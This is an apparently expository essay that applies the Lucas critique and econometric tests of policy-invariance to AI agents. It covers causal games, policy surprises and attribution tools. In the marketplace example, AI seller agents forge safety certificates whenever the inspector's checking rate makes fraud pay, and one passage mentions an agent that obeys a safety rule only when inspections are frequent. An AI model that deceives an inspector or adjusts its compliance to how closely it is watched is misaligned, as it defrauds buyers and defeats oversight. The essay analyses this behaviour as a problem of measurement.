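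A simplified version works for the paper market. Suppose the old buyer's purchase prices varied independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 4. A single purchase at 106 is 1.5 standard deviations from normal, which would hardly make a seller suspicious. Nine purchases in a row at 104 total 36 more than usual. The standard deviation of a nine-purchase total is 12, so this is three standard deviations from normal. The seller has much better reason to suspect a new buyer here, although each price is less unusual. In Leeper and Zha's model, too, a small, persistent action is more likely to upset the old relationships than a large, brief one.

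By this measure, many of the actions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers were modest in postwar US data, and some of these still changed economic forecasts enough to matter for its decisions. So old relationships can be useful for policy even if Lucas is right about larger changes.

The measure assumes that people learn about the regime only from what the authority does. But a seller who reads about the firm's new buying agent in a press release doesn't need to see nine purchases to detect the change. A large value also doesn't prove there is a problem, because the two regimes may be so similar that confusing them does no harm.

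### Why forecasts fail

*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) argues that forecasts usually fail because the long-run average of some variable has moved unexpectedly. Some economists had instead taken the forecasting failures of the 1970s as evidence for Lucas's critique.

Suppose this month's paper price is 50 plus half of last month's, plus a random shock. The price then averages 100. If the rule changes to 20 plus 0.8 times last month's price, the average is still 100, so the old equation's forecasts are still right on average, though too high in some months and too low in others. If instead the 50 becomes 53, the average price rises to 106 and the old equation's forecasts are too low by 3 on average. A forecaster would soon notice the second change but could easily miss the first. The first matters more to someone who wants to know how long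 the effects of a shock will last, because after three months the effect of a shock of 10 has shrunk to 1.25 under the old rule but only to 5.12 under the rule with 0.8.

Hendry simulated a larger version with two variables and 120 periods. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of almost every coefficient while keeping the averages constant. His test detected the change less than 25% of the time, even when he tested for a break at the right date. In a similar simulation by Hendry and Santos, the detection rate was below 15% after a radical change to every coefficient. A small shift in the constants, which moved the averages, was almost always detectable, even if it lasted a single period.

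If Hendry is right, a run of bad forecasts is weak evidence that people have changed how they respond to policy. Such a change could still be the cause, because a new strategy can move an average. If sellers discover that the new buyer will pay more, they may raise the average price from 100 to 106, and the old forecasts will then fail because the sellers adapted. Hendry allows for this, but his analysis of forecast errors can't distinguish it from a rise in the cost of wood pulp.

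Hendry's simulations also weaken the evidence for his own side. If tests rarely detect large changes in how people respond, then decades of tests that found no change are less reassuring. Hendry concedes that an economist who misses such a change may fit one equation across both periods and get even the direction of a policy's effect wrong. He expects most policy changes to move averages as well, which would expose the mistake quickly, but admits that this is "cold comfort" to a policymaker who has already acted on the wrong estimate.

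### Tests that miss real shifts

Lubik and Surico (2006, published in a journal in 2010) argue in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* that the usual tests have another flaw. A new policy can change how noisy the economy is as well as how people respond. The standard test assumes that the noise is the same before and after the change, and uses a single estimate of it to assess whether the two periods differ. If the noise has fallen sharply, that estimate is wrong for both periods.

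To see how much this matters, they simulated an economy in which the central bank starts responding much more strongly to inflation, roughly as the Federal Reserve did under Volcker. The unexplained variation in output and inflation fell by more than half. The table shows how often each test, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, detected the shift in people's behaviour.

| Equation and quarters of data | Standard test | Test that allows for changed noise |
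|---|---|---|
| Output, 82 before and 61 after | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation, 82 before and 61 after | 9% | 45% |
| Output, 150 before and 150 after | 3% | 12% |
| Inflation, 150 before and 150 after | 19% | 78% |

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real shift, and the standard test had almost none with samples of realistic length. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a relationship has shifted or stayed the same. If a test with 9% power finds no shift, the probability of a shift falls only from 50% to 49%. With 45% power, it falls to 37%. Ten independent tests with 9% power, all finding no shift, would lower it only to 39%. If the studies that Ericsson and Irons collected had power like this, their near-unanimity adds little evidence against a shift.

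These tests are not always this weak. In the same simulations, the standard test detected the change in the central bank's own behaviour 91% of the time. Rudebusch points out that researchers have used such tests to find breaks in other models, including the supposedly deep ones that Estrella and Fuhrer examined. Low power may mean that the test is poor at detecting even a large shift, or that the shift is too small to matter. For output, the corrected test still missed the shift more than 80% of the time, but Lubik and Surico think the effect may have been small.

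Lubik and Surico also disagree with Rudebusch about the 1970s. They assume that the Federal Reserve responded so weakly to inflation that the economy had many possible equilibria, and that the later, stronger policy left only one. Rudebusch ruled this out when he raised the early response to 1.1. When Lubik and Surico simulated a policy change with a single equilibrium both before and after, even the corrected test detected the shift in inflation only 23% of the time. So whether the effects Lucas described were large in this period depends partly on how weak the earlier policy was.

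Lubik and Surico then tested US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no shift in output or inflation, while the corrected test found shifts in both. The estimated break in the Federal Reserve's behaviour came in 1980, followed by breaks in inflation in 1981 and output in 1983. This order fits with people adapting to the new policy. But shocks to the economy may also have become smaller after the early 1980s, and the dates can't rule this out. Lubik and Surico reply that smaller shocks would explain why inflation became less volatile, but not why its movements became so much less persistent. They acknowledge that this reply depends on their model of the economy.

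More recently, Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020) claimed support for Lucas from the financial crisis. In *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested*, they examined US money demand from 1990 to 2015. Their equations for wealth, national output, short-term interest rates and money demand included a variable for the period from late 2008, when the Federal Reserve began quantitative easing (large-scale purchases of financial assets). The variable was statistically significant in all four equations, so they rejected superexogeneity.

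This evidence is weaker than the verdict suggests. In the money-demand equation, the variable was significant only at the 10% level (t = 1.802), so by the 5% standard the other studies used, there was no shift. The same was true of the interest-rate equation, which comes closest of the four to describing policy. A separate stability check found the money-demand equation stable throughout. The variable also covers everything else that happened after late 2008, including a banking panic in which people might have held more cash under any policy. Hendry and Santos dismissed a rejection at the 5% level as minimal evidence, but Karimova and colleagues treated one at the 10% level as support for the critique. Such borderline results are weak evidence for or against it.

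### Applying the tests to AI agents

There is a reasonable case for using old data to predict how people will respond to a modest change in monetary policy, but it is much harder to extend that case to AI agents. A household has little to gain from rethinking its cash holdings each time the central bank changes policy, and it may take years to notice the change. The paper sellers can earn more on every case by adapting to the new buyer, and their owners can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon. We need evidence about AI agents themselves to know whether they adapt faster, because the stability of British money demand in the 1970s doesn't help answer that question.

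AI agents should at least be easier to test. Lubik and Surico simulated about 140 quarters of data to match the length of the real record, but an operator with access to the selling agents could run thousands of negotiations in a day. She could also choose when to swap the buyer. A month after the swap, she might send the sellers the old buyer's usual opening offers under the new buyer's name to see whether they still respond to those offers in the same way. She should vary the offers too, because Hendry's simulations suggest that checking only average prices could miss a large change in how sellers respond.

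The result would be most useful if it set an upper limit on the size of the shift. In the invented example, the new agent lowered the price by 2 and the sellers' response raised it by 8. Suppose careful testing had instead shown that any change in the sellers' strategies added at most 0.5 to the price. The finance director could then say that the swap had lowered the price by between 1.5 and 2, and it would hardly matter whether she counted the sellers' response as part of the agent's effect. A test that merely found no significant shift in one month of noisy prices would not give her that limit, because the response might still have added 0.5 or 8.

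## Using past policy surprises to predict a new regime

An upper limit on the sellers' response is enough only if the limit is small. If the response could be large, the analyst has to predict it, and Lucas's argument suggests that data from the old regime can't help her, because they show people's strategies under only one policy. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, argue that old data can help, because authorities sometimes depart from their own rules, and people's reactions to these surprises can show how they would behave under a different rule.

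### Building a new rule out of surprises

A central bank can surprise people by changing the interest rate today, or by announcing today that it will change the rate later. McKay and Wolf prove that in a broad class of linear models, the effects of both kinds of surprise are enough to calculate what would have happened under another policy rule. The economist must measure the effects of announcements about every future date, but she doesn't need to know anyone's goals, the equations of the economy, or the old rule.

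This works because people in these models respond only to the interest rates they expect. A household deciding whether to borrow considers the rate this year and next, regardless of whether the central bank is following a rule or departing from one. If a mix of surprises under the old rule produces the same expected rates as the new rule would, people will behave as they would under the new rule.

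Suppose that under the old rule, some shock lowers output by 2 and the central bank responds by lowering the interest rate by 0.5. Past surprises show that an unexpected rise of 1 in the rate lowers output by 1. The economist wants to know what would have happened under the rule rate = 0.5 × output. She looks for a surprise s that makes the new rule hold:

−0.5 + s = 0.5 × (−2 − s)

The answer is s = −1/3, so output falls by 1.67 and the rate by 0.83. If she had applied the new rule to the old fall in output, she would have predicted a rate cut of 1, which is too large because the cut itself raises output.

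The calculation changes if the effects last longer. Suppose the shock also lowers output by 1 and the rate by 0.25 in the next quarter, and that announcing a rate 1 point higher for next quarter lowers output by 1 in both quarters. The new rule now has to hold in both quarters, which requires an immediate surprise of −0.28 and an announced surprise of −0.17 for next quarter. Output falls by only 1.56 this quarter, because people know next quarter's rate will be lower.

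An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses only immediate surprises, with a new one each quarter. Here it would give the original answer of −1.67 for this quarter. People in that calculation expect the central bank to return to its old rule next quarter, and are surprised again when it doesn't. Leeper and Zha dealt with this problem by considering only actions too small to change expectations. McKay and Wolf instead put all the surprises at the start, so that people expect the new rule to continue.

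A path of 20 quarters may require 20 different kinds of surprise, but economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the mix of available surprises that comes closest to satisfying the new rule, and check how large the remaining gap is.

### What the theorem leaves out

In his lecture slides *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, Wolf calls the main assumption "instrument sufficiency". People must respond to policy only through the policy instrument, here the interest rate. This fails if people also use the policy rule to interpret what they see, as producers do in Lucas's own model, where they can't tell local price rises from general ones. McKay and Wolf name that model as an exception and show in their *Supplement* (2023) that the producers' response to price surprises changes when the authority changes how strongly it reacts to output.

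The other main assumption is linearity, meaning that a surprise twice as large must have twice the effect, whether the economy is strong or weak. Only people's responses have to be linear, so the central bank's rule can have kinks, such as an interest rate that can't go below zero. McKay and Wolf say the method suits changes in how policy reacts to economic ups and downs, but is unlikely to work for changes in long-run averages such as the inflation target.

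The theorem covers neither of the policy changes in the earlier Phillips-curve example, because one raised average inflation and the other changed how producers interpreted prices. Lucas's example of temporary tax credits seems to fit better, since firms' decisions depended on whether they would get a credit this year and in later years.

*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes the result as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". That is fair, but the scope is wide enough to include most standard models of monetary policy and some in which people pay too little attention to the future. Lucas showed that predicting a new regime from data on an old one requires an outside assumption. McKay and Wolf show that this assumption can be much weaker than a complete theory of what people want.

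### How well it works on real data

McKay and Wolf applied the method to US data from 1969 to 2007, using two existing measures of surprises by the Federal Reserve. One mostly captures short-lived changes in the interest rate, and the other captures more gradual ones. They asked how the economy would have responded to a technology shock affecting investment under five alternative policy rules. Mixing the two surprises reproduced four of the rules fairly accurately. It failed for a rule that holds the interest rate fixed, because even in the best mix the rate fell too much at first.

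They also estimated how much steadier the economy would have been if the Federal Reserve had used these two kinds of surprise to stabilise output and average inflation as well as possible. The standard deviation of output around its normal level would have been 1.27% instead of 1.52%, and that of inflation 1.38% instead of 1.69%. The 1.27% estimate is quite uncertain, with a 68% range from 1.06% to 1.44%.

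In *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, Fujiwara and Pagan (2024) accept the theorem but doubt that anyone can measure the effects it requires. If three kinds of shock move inflation and the interest rate, an economist with data on only those two variables can't work out which shock happened when. Adding announced surprises makes this worse, because each is another shock. The table shows results from small invented economies where Fujiwara and Pagan knew the right answer.

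| Problem | Correct response of inflation, first two periods | Method's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A standard statistical model misidentifies the surprises | 1.99, 1.00 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| Two kinds of surprise are available and six are needed | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.24, −0.22 |
| Policy also affects inflation directly, not only through the interest rate | 1.99, 1.00 | −6.49, −7.56 |

With the surprises missing in the second row, the analyst would at least see a problem, because her best mix would fail to satisfy the new rule. The third row is more worrying because the mix satisfies the new rule exactly, yet the answer has the wrong sign and nothing in the calculation shows the mistake.

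The first row is less damaging than it looks because McKay and Wolf don't deduce the surprises from output and inflation alone. They use separate evidence, such as movements in futures prices when the Federal Reserve makes an announcement. Fujiwara and Pagan reply that this adds the assumption that each measure isolates the surprise it is supposed to capture. They estimated inflation's response to one of the two measures in three ways and got quite different results. Their objection has force, but it concerns the quality of the available measures and could weaken if the measures improve.

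In *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) acknowledge that the evidence is also limited because nearly all the surprises economists have measured changed interest rates only briefly, including those that were supposed to be about the distant future. To predict the effects of longer-lasting changes, they use structural models that match the measured short-run effects. They then check how much the models add to the evidence from the surprises.

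For the average US business cycle between 1960 and 2019, the models added relatively little to the evidence from policy surprises. The surprises alone implied that a different policy could have reduced the standard deviation of output from 3.05 to 2.15, and four different models put the figure between 1.54 and 1.80. For the inflation that began in 2021, which was forecast to last for years, the surprises alone were "largely uninformative". The best policy under models with fully rational price-setters was lower interest rates than forecast at first and tighter policy later, while under models whose price-setters discount the distant future it was to raise rates faster. All four models fitted the measured surprises about equally well, so those data couldn't settle which policy was right.

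Caravello and colleagues also argue that the economist doesn't need to identify every other shock, as long as her forecasts are nearly as good as those of someone who could. In a simulated economy with seven kinds of shock, data on just three variables gave accurate results. This answers part of Fujiwara and Pagan's complaint, although Caravello and colleagues don't cite them. But the simulation assumes that the economist already knows the effects of every policy surprise, which is the assumption Fujiwara and Pagan find hardest to believe.

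Even good measurements leave a policymaker with some uncertainty about a policy's effects. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares a policymaker who treats the best estimates as exact with one who averages over the plausible range of effects. In its simulations, the first typically fell about three times as far short of the best possible policy as the second when they announced a path in advance, and almost eight times as far short when they used a series of unannounced surprises.

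### Surprising AI agents

An operator using this method on AI agents has a large advantage over a central bank's economists because she can create the surprises herself. She therefore knows their size and timing, which the economists have to infer from noisy data.

In the paper market, the highest price the buyer will accept corresponds to the interest rate. The old buyer's limit was 120 and the seller charged 100. Suppose the firm announces that the limit will be 124 for one week. The profit-maximising seller from the earlier example will charge 102, while the seller that adds 25% to its cost will still charge 100. The firm couldn't distinguish these two sellers from past prices, but it can from their responses to the surprise, without knowing what either seller wants. For a new buyer with a limit of 132, the firm would correctly predict a price of 106 from the first seller and 100 from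 the second. The finance director could also use the measured responses to assess whether some other new agent would have done better.

One week's surprise isn't enough if sellers can store paper, because a seller that expects the buyer to pay more next month may hold back stock and raise its price now. The firm would therefore also need to announce limits for later dates and measure the response to each announcement. It would have to honour those limits, since sellers that caught it bluffing would ignore the next announcement.

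Short surprises may also miss slower adaptation, much as they do in monetary policy. A higher limit for a week may change the prices that selling agents ask, but it gives their owners much less reason to retrain them than a permanent change would. To measure the effect of retraining, the firm might have to keep the higher limit in place for months.

Thresholds would break the method because they make responses non-linear. Suppose a seller charges 100 until the limit reaches 125 and then charges 110. The trial at 124 shows no response, so the firm predicts a price of 100 at a limit of 132, which is 10 too low. An agent that follows a safety rule only when inspections are frequent enough would mislead a regulator in the same way. McKay and Wolf give a version of their theorem that allows responses of any shape, but using it requires knowing the effects of surprises of every size, at every date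 and after every possible history. An operator could instead try a limit of 132 directly, but if she has to do so for months, she is no longer predicting the new regime because she has already introduced it.

McKay and Wolf's theorem allows the authority's rule to change during the period that supplies the data, as long as everyone else's behaviour stays stable. So the firm could combine measurements from before and after it replaced its own buyer. But if half the sellers have since switched to a new model, the earlier measurements no longer describe the current sellers as a group. If the sellers' owners switched models because of the new buyer, the switch is part of the response that the firm was trying to predict.

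Whether an agent that reads the buyer's published rule also breaks the method depends on what the rule contains. McKay and Wolf already assume that people understand the new rule, so a seller that reads it only to find out next month's limit is behaving as the theorem requires.

The method fails if the seller also learns from the rule how the buyer will react to what the seller does. Suppose the new buyer will pay up to 132, but under its published rule it will then stop ordering for a month from anyone who charged more than 104. The profit-maximising seller reads this and charges 104 instead of 106. The buyer never has to carry out the threat, so its limit stays at 132, as it would have without the threat. No mix of surprises about the limit could have predicted the lower price, because the seller is responding to the rule itself.

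Households don't face this problem with a central bank, which won't change the interest rate because one family borrowed more. But many AI agents will deal with each other directly and have good reason to care how the other side would react to a higher price or a broken agreement. For agents like these, the firm would have to publish the threat and see what the sellers do.

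## Does saying what an AI system caused require policy-invariance?

Modelling agents' goals, testing for shifts and measuring responses to surprises are ways to learn how agents behave after they adapt. An investigator needs to know this only if her claim is about adapted agents, and people who make attribution claims rarely specify whether theirs are. In the paper market, the new buyer had either lowered the price by 2 or raised it by 6, depending on whether the claim was about adapted agents.

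The difference can be much starker. Say that an online marketplace requires sellers' AI agents to submit a safety certificate with every product, and that an AI inspector checks a randomly chosen share q of the submissions. It recognises every fraudulent one that it checks. Fraud that gets through earns the seller 1, and fraud that the inspector detects costs the seller 3, so the expected gain from cheating is

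(1 − q) × 1 − q × 3 = 1 − 4q

Cheating is profitable only if q is below 0.25. In the past q has ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, and no seller has cheated. It is now 0.4, and the marketplace's manager is thinking of switching to a cheaper inspector that would lower q to 0.1. She asks how much undetected fraud the current inspector prevents compared with the cheaper one. If the sellers keep their present strategies, it prevents none, because they would stay honest under either inspector. If they all adapt, every submission under the cheaper inspector will be fraudulent and 90% will get through, so the current inspector prevents undetected fraud in 90% of submissions.

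### A graph of events and a layer of strategies

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed a way to write down both answers. Their *causal games* start from a graph of events, with arrows from causes to effects. In the marketplace, the events are whether a seller cheats, whether the inspector checks the seller's submission, and what the seller earns. Arrows run from cheating and checking to earnings. No arrow runs from checking to cheating, because the seller submits before it can know whether the inspector will check, so on this graph alone, fewer checks can't lead to more fraud.

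The second layer shows where each event's probabilities come from. The seller's strategy determines how likely the seller is to cheat, and q determines how likely the inspector is to check. An arrow runs from q to the seller's strategy because the best strategy depends on q. An ordinary causal graph has no such arrow because it leaves out agents who adapt.

The analyst completes the game by stating which strategies each agent might choose, given everything else in the second layer. She can assume that agents optimise, or that they settle for something nearly as good. Here optimising sellers stay honest when q is above 0.25 and cheat when it is below. At exactly 0.25 neither choice is better for them, so undetected fraud could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. When agents could reasonably settle on different strategies, a causal game therefore gives a set of answers, and the analyst can check what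 holds for all of them.

The two kinds of intervention differ in the order of the calculation. For a post-policy intervention, the analyst first works out the sellers' strategies when the rate of checks, q, is 0.4, and only then lowers q to 0.1. The sellers are already honest, so undetected fraud stays at zero. For a pre-policy intervention, she lowers q first and then works out the strategies, and undetected fraud is 90%. As in the earlier example of the mouse, the result depends on what the agents know. Hammond and colleagues add that who moves first in the game makes no difference.

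Some sellers may hear about a change while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to changes that only some agents can see. The analyst lets the uninformed agents choose first and fixes their strategies, then makes the change, and then lets the informed agents choose. If half of the sellers learn of the cut, that half cheats and 90% of its fraud gets through, so 45% of all submissions are undetected fraud. As special cases, the intervention is fully post-policy if nobody knows about the change and fully pre-policy if everybody does.

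Their method also covers cases where agents believe in a change that never happens. If the manager announces a cut to 0.1 and secretly leaves the rate at 0.4, sellers who believe her will cheat, and the inspector will miss 60% of the fraud.

| What happens | What sellers believe | Undetected fraud, share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks fall to 0.1 | All still expect 0.4 | 0% |
| Checks fall to 0.1 | Half expect 0.1 | 45% |
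| Checks fall to 0.1 | All expect 0.1 | 90% |
| Checks stay at 0.4 | All expect 0.1 | 60% |

A reward can even have the opposite of its usual effect when only some agents know about it. Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if neither did. If both betray, they serve two years each. If both stay silent, they normally serve one year each, but the authorities now offer to free them both and tell only one of them. The informed prisoner might now reasonably stay silent, while the other still betrays. If the informed prisoner stays silent half the time, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, although the only change was to make one outcome better.

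### When the old strategies are enough

For some claims about the past, the post-policy answer is the right one. Suppose a software fault cut the inspector's checking rate to 0.1 for one night, and no seller could have noticed. The fault caused no undetected fraud, because the sellers had chosen their strategies expecting a rate of 0.4 and kept to them. The manager can establish this without knowing how sellers would respond to a lower rate. Lucas's argument doesn't apply to her claim, because as far as the sellers knew, the regime never changed.

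Economists have a broader reason for not demanding too much invariance. Marschak's maxim, named after the economist whom Lucas cited, holds that an analyst needs to know only as much about a system's structure as her question requires. Hendry and Santos built a similar restraint into their test, and Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, defines structural models without requiring their parameters to be invariant to every intervention. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, warns that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. If so, anyone who insisted on them could never make a causal claim about people or markets.

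The marketplace's records show that fraud stayed at zero when the inspector lowered its inspection rate from 0.5 to 0.3, and the sellers had plenty of time to notice the cut. The manager can say that the cut caused no fraud, whether or not she means to allow for the sellers' adaptation. Her claim covers only changes between 0.3 and 0.5, the range her evidence covers.

A cut to 0.1 is outside that range, so the manager can't tell from the records what it would do. Sellers who stop being honest at 0.25 would have produced the same records as sellers whose training or instructions keep them honest even if nobody checks. In the second case the inspector prevents nothing, even after everyone has adapted. The manager can reach 90% only because the example gives the sellers' payoffs and assumes that they care about nothing else. So the pre-policy claim requires that sellers choose their strategies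 in the same way at 0.1 as they did at 0.4, though the strategies themselves need not be policy-invariant.

Whether a causal claim is about the past or the future doesn't settle whether it needs the old strategies or the new ones. Suppose a seller made an honest submission last Tuesday and the inspector didn't check it. Tuesday's inspections didn't make the submission honest, because the seller couldn't know beforehand whether the inspector would look. But the seller was honest because it expected a 40% chance of a check. If it had expected 10%, it would have cheated. The inspector therefore did cause the honest submission, through the seller's strategy, and an investigator who held that strategy fixed would miss this.

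Questions about what would have happened are harder to answer when agents could have settled on several strategies. Suppose the rate was exactly 0.25 last month, the sellers were honest anyway, and someone asks what would have happened if the inspector had sent its monthly report to a different office. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to answer. One is to work out all the strategies again, which ignores the fact that these sellers were honest and gives an answer anywhere from 0 to 75%. The other is to keep every strategy that the change couldn't have affected, which gives zero. They mostly use the first because it is simpler, but the second is better here because an attribution claim about a particular month should use what the investigator knows about that month.

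### Replacement, regulation and blame

The manager originally asked about replacing the inspector, and the post-policy answer is nearly useless for that decision because sellers will deal with the new inspector for months. If she buys the new one because the old one "prevented nothing", her reasoning will hold on the first day but may be badly wrong by the end of the quarter.

Regulators are in the same position, because they normally publish their rules. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of home insurance in the United Kingdom. Two firms charge new customers £206, the cost of supplying a policy, and renewing customers £244. The Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator, had proposed banning firms from charging the two groups different prices, and expected renewing customers to pay less. In the model, renewing customers pay more. The firms learn of the ban before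 they set their prices, and one charges £288 and the other £250. An analyst who assumed that everyone would get the £206 price would miss this increase. The reason given for it is that 28% of customers never switch, so a firm does better by overcharging them than by competing for the rest. If the regulator also removes the £38 cost of switching, both firms charge £224.

The exact prices are doubtful. At £288 and £250, customers who shop around are indifferent between staying with the more expensive firm and leaving it. If they stay, the cheaper firm could win them all by cutting its price by £1. If they leave, the more expensive firm could keep them all with the same cut. It is hard to see why both firms would keep these prices. This is a reason to solve the model more carefully, but it doesn't justify holding the firms' strategies fixed, because the ban is meant to change how they set prices.

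Blame is less clear-cut. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an agent is at least somewhat to blame for harm if a change in its behaviour leaves another agent with only one rational response, and that response causes the harm. On this view, a manager who openly cut inspections to 0.1 would share the blame for the fraud that followed. She can share it even though the sellers chose to cheat, because the fraud also depended on the cut. Her blame also depends on what she could have foreseen. She had never seen a seller cheat, although anyone who knew the payoffs could have worked out that 0.1 was too low.

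A post-policy claim is useful in disputes about blame. Suppose a software fault made the inspector miss a forged certificate for a dangerous product. The buyer would want to know whether a working inspector would have caught that certificate. The inspector's vendor could not credibly defend itself by arguing that sellers would have forged their certificates more cleverly if they had expected a better inspector.

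### What attribution tools hold fixed

Researchers have begun to build software that divides credit for an outcome among several AI agents. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) scores an agent by replacing it with one that acts at random and measuring how much worse the group does. In one test, two agents crossing a small grid scored 7.69 together. Replacing the first agent lowered the score to 2.82 and replacing the second lowered it to 2.36, so the second gets slightly more credit. In another test, two agents hunted a third, and replacing one hunter raised the score from 0 to 8.33.

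Weinberg uses a statistical model, fitted to the record of past interactions, to predict how the other agents would react to the replacement, rather than rerunning them. Weinberg describes these agents as adapting, but in the sense used here they don't, because their actions change while their strategies stay the same. The paper lists the assumption of unchanging strategies among its limitations.

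In the marketplace, this method would give the inspector no credit for preventing fraud. An inspector that chose at random whether to check each submission would check half of them. That is more than the real one checks, so the sellers would stay honest. Changing the baseline to an inspector that never checks wouldn't help, because the model would have been trained on records that contain no fraud and would predict none. But with no checks, sellers who cheat whenever it is profitable would forge everything.

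MACIE also uses *Shapley values*, a standard way to divide a joint effect among its causes. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could have been added. In the marketplace, the causes are the cut in checks and the sellers' switch to cheating. The cut adds nothing if it comes first, and 30 points if the sellers are already cheating, since undetected fraud then rises from 60% to 90%. Its share is 15 points, and the sellers' share is 75. The method is attractive because the shares add up to the full 90 points. But it treats the two causes as if each could have been chosen without affecting the other, when the sellers switched because of the cut. The cut's share of 15 points is therefore neither its post-policy effect, which is 0, nor its pre-policy effect, which is 90.

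The tests of MACIE provide little evidence of how it would perform on deployed agents, because they cover only 90 runs of four small simulated tasks, with two or three agents in each. Weinberg's account of the tests also isn't always consistent. Weinberg writes in the discussion that all the traffic lights in one task helped, but the results show that each of them did worse than a random light.

A more direct approach, *counterfactual replay*, reruns the real agents. An investigator goes back to a point in the record, deletes or changes one message or action, and lets the system run from there. Liu and Li (2026) survey these methods in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* and rank them above methods that only trace which information an agent used, because a replay tests whether the outcome changes. One replay method for teams of agents keeps everything before a decision the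 same, tries different messages from one agent, and compares the results.

Liu and Li also explain why replay fails outside the laboratory. An agent may have sent a payment or permanently deleted a file. Websites and other services change, and part of their state never appears in the agents' text logs. With several agents, changing one agent's message also changes the information available to all the others, and deleting one step at a time can't reveal a failure that required two steps together.

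Better records would ease most of these problems, but a perfect replay would still run the same models with the same instructions, so it would show what those sellers would have done that night. If a notice about the lower inspection rate would have reached them, the investigator can add it to their inputs, and sellers that respond to such notices will start to cheat in the replay. That answers part of the manager's question, even though one could describe the cheating as a new action under an old strategy. The replay leaves out anything the sellers' owners would have done over the following weeks, such as rewriting a prompt or retraining a model, unless the investigator simulates that too.

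Even when nobody adapts, an attribution can go wrong if the comparison is poor. *Agent Policy-Value Audit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI trading agent that could bet on a rise in a company's share price, bet on a fall, or stay out before each of 723 earnings announcements. The agent earned 15.2 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) more per announcement than a simple rule. Most of the difference came from bets on a rise where the rule had stayed out. Those shares rose by 67 basis points on average, so picking among them at random would also have made money.

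To allow for this, the researchers kept the number of each kind of change the agent had made to the rule's decisions, but reassigned the changes at random among the announcements where they were possible. The random versions earned 25.8 points per announcement more than the rule, whereas using the agent raised returns by 15.2. So the agent's readiness to bet added 25.8 points to returns, and its choice of which announcements to bet on lowered them by 10.6.

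Chen and colleagues then measured how often the usual test makes this mistake. They used the real returns to simulate agents with no skill at choosing announcements, and ran each test 5,000 times, set to wrongly find skill 5% of the time. The usual test, which checks only whether the agent beat the rule, found skill in 11.6% of runs, and theirs did so in 5.3%. This is good evidence that the usual test is biased in such markets. The evidence about the trading agent is much weaker. Its gain of 15.2 has a 95% range of −45.2 to 69.2, and agents that choose at random would often get a result at least as far from the benchmark as −10.6 (p = 0.63).

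The audit also assumes that the agent's own trades don't move prices. This is reasonable for one small fund, and Chen and colleagues state it openly, but it makes every figure post-policy. If hundreds of funds ran the same agent, their buying could push prices up before each announcement, and the 25.8 points might disappear along with the 15.2.

### Settling which effect a claim refers to

Two people may agree on every fact about the marketplace and still disagree about whether the inspector prevents fraud, because one is imagining a cut in checks that no seller hears about and the other is imagining one that every seller hears about. They could settle the dispute by saying what they are comparing the inspector with and which sellers would have known about the difference. If a share s of the sellers would have learned that checks had fallen to 0.1, then under the assumptions of the example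 the inspector prevents undetected fraud in 0.9 × s of submissions, so the claim is incomplete without a value for s.

The right value usually depends on the purpose of the claim. The manager choosing an inspector should use the share who would find out while the new inspector is in service. An engineer investigating a one-night fault should use the share who could have found out that night. A contract that pays the inspector's vendor for each fraud it prevents should specify the comparison, because the vendor will prefer 90% and the marketplace will prefer 0%.

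The manager can look up some of this in her records, including whether the marketplace announced a change, which sellers opened the notice, and perhaps when the sellers' owners updated them. For a change that never happened, she has to estimate what the sellers would have noticed. Sellers might work out the inspection rate from how often the inspector checks their own submissions. The chance that ten in a row go unchecked is 0.6% at a rate of 0.4 and 35% at a rate of 0.1, so a seller that sees ten go unchecked has a strong hint that something has changed. An agent that lists ten products an hour could have that hint within an hour, while one that lists ten a year would need about a year.

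Sellers who know about the cut may not act on it, and the manager could test whether they do. She could lower the rate to 0.1 for two randomly chosen groups of sellers, tell only one group, and secretly examine every submission afterwards to count the fraud. She would get the post-policy effect from the uninformed group for as long as it stayed uninformed, and the pre-policy effect from the informed group, provided she ran the trial long enough for the sellers' owners to respond as well.

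## How far and how fast do AI agents change strategy?

The manager's trial has to last long enough for the sellers' owners to respond, which could take an afternoon or a year. The behavior of an agent built on a language model can change in at least four ways. The times in the table are rough.

| What changes | Time before behaviour changes | What an investigator could check later |
|---|---|---|
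| Text in the agent's context, such as a notice or a new instruction | Seconds | Logs of the text, if the operator keeps them |
| Notes the agent stores between tasks | Hours to weeks | The notes, unless the agent has overwritten them |
| The model's weights, when the owner retrains it | Days to months | The old and new weights, which show that something changed but not why |
| The model itself, when the owner or provider swaps it | Minutes, once the new model exists | A version number, if anyone recorded it |

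An AI seller that raises its price after reading a notice may still be following its old strategy. But last month's prices are no longer a good guide to what it will charge, so the change matters as much to an analyst as retraining does.

Swapping the model makes attribution harder, because it can change many agents at once when nothing in their market has changed. Say that 60 of 100 paper sellers use the same model, and its provider updates it in the week that the firm replaces its buyer. If the update leads those sellers to ask every buyer for 5 more per case, the average price across all 100 rises by 3. This isn't adaptation, because no change of regime prompted it. The finance director could detect the update's effect by comparing those 60 sellers with the other 40, if she knows which model each seller uses.

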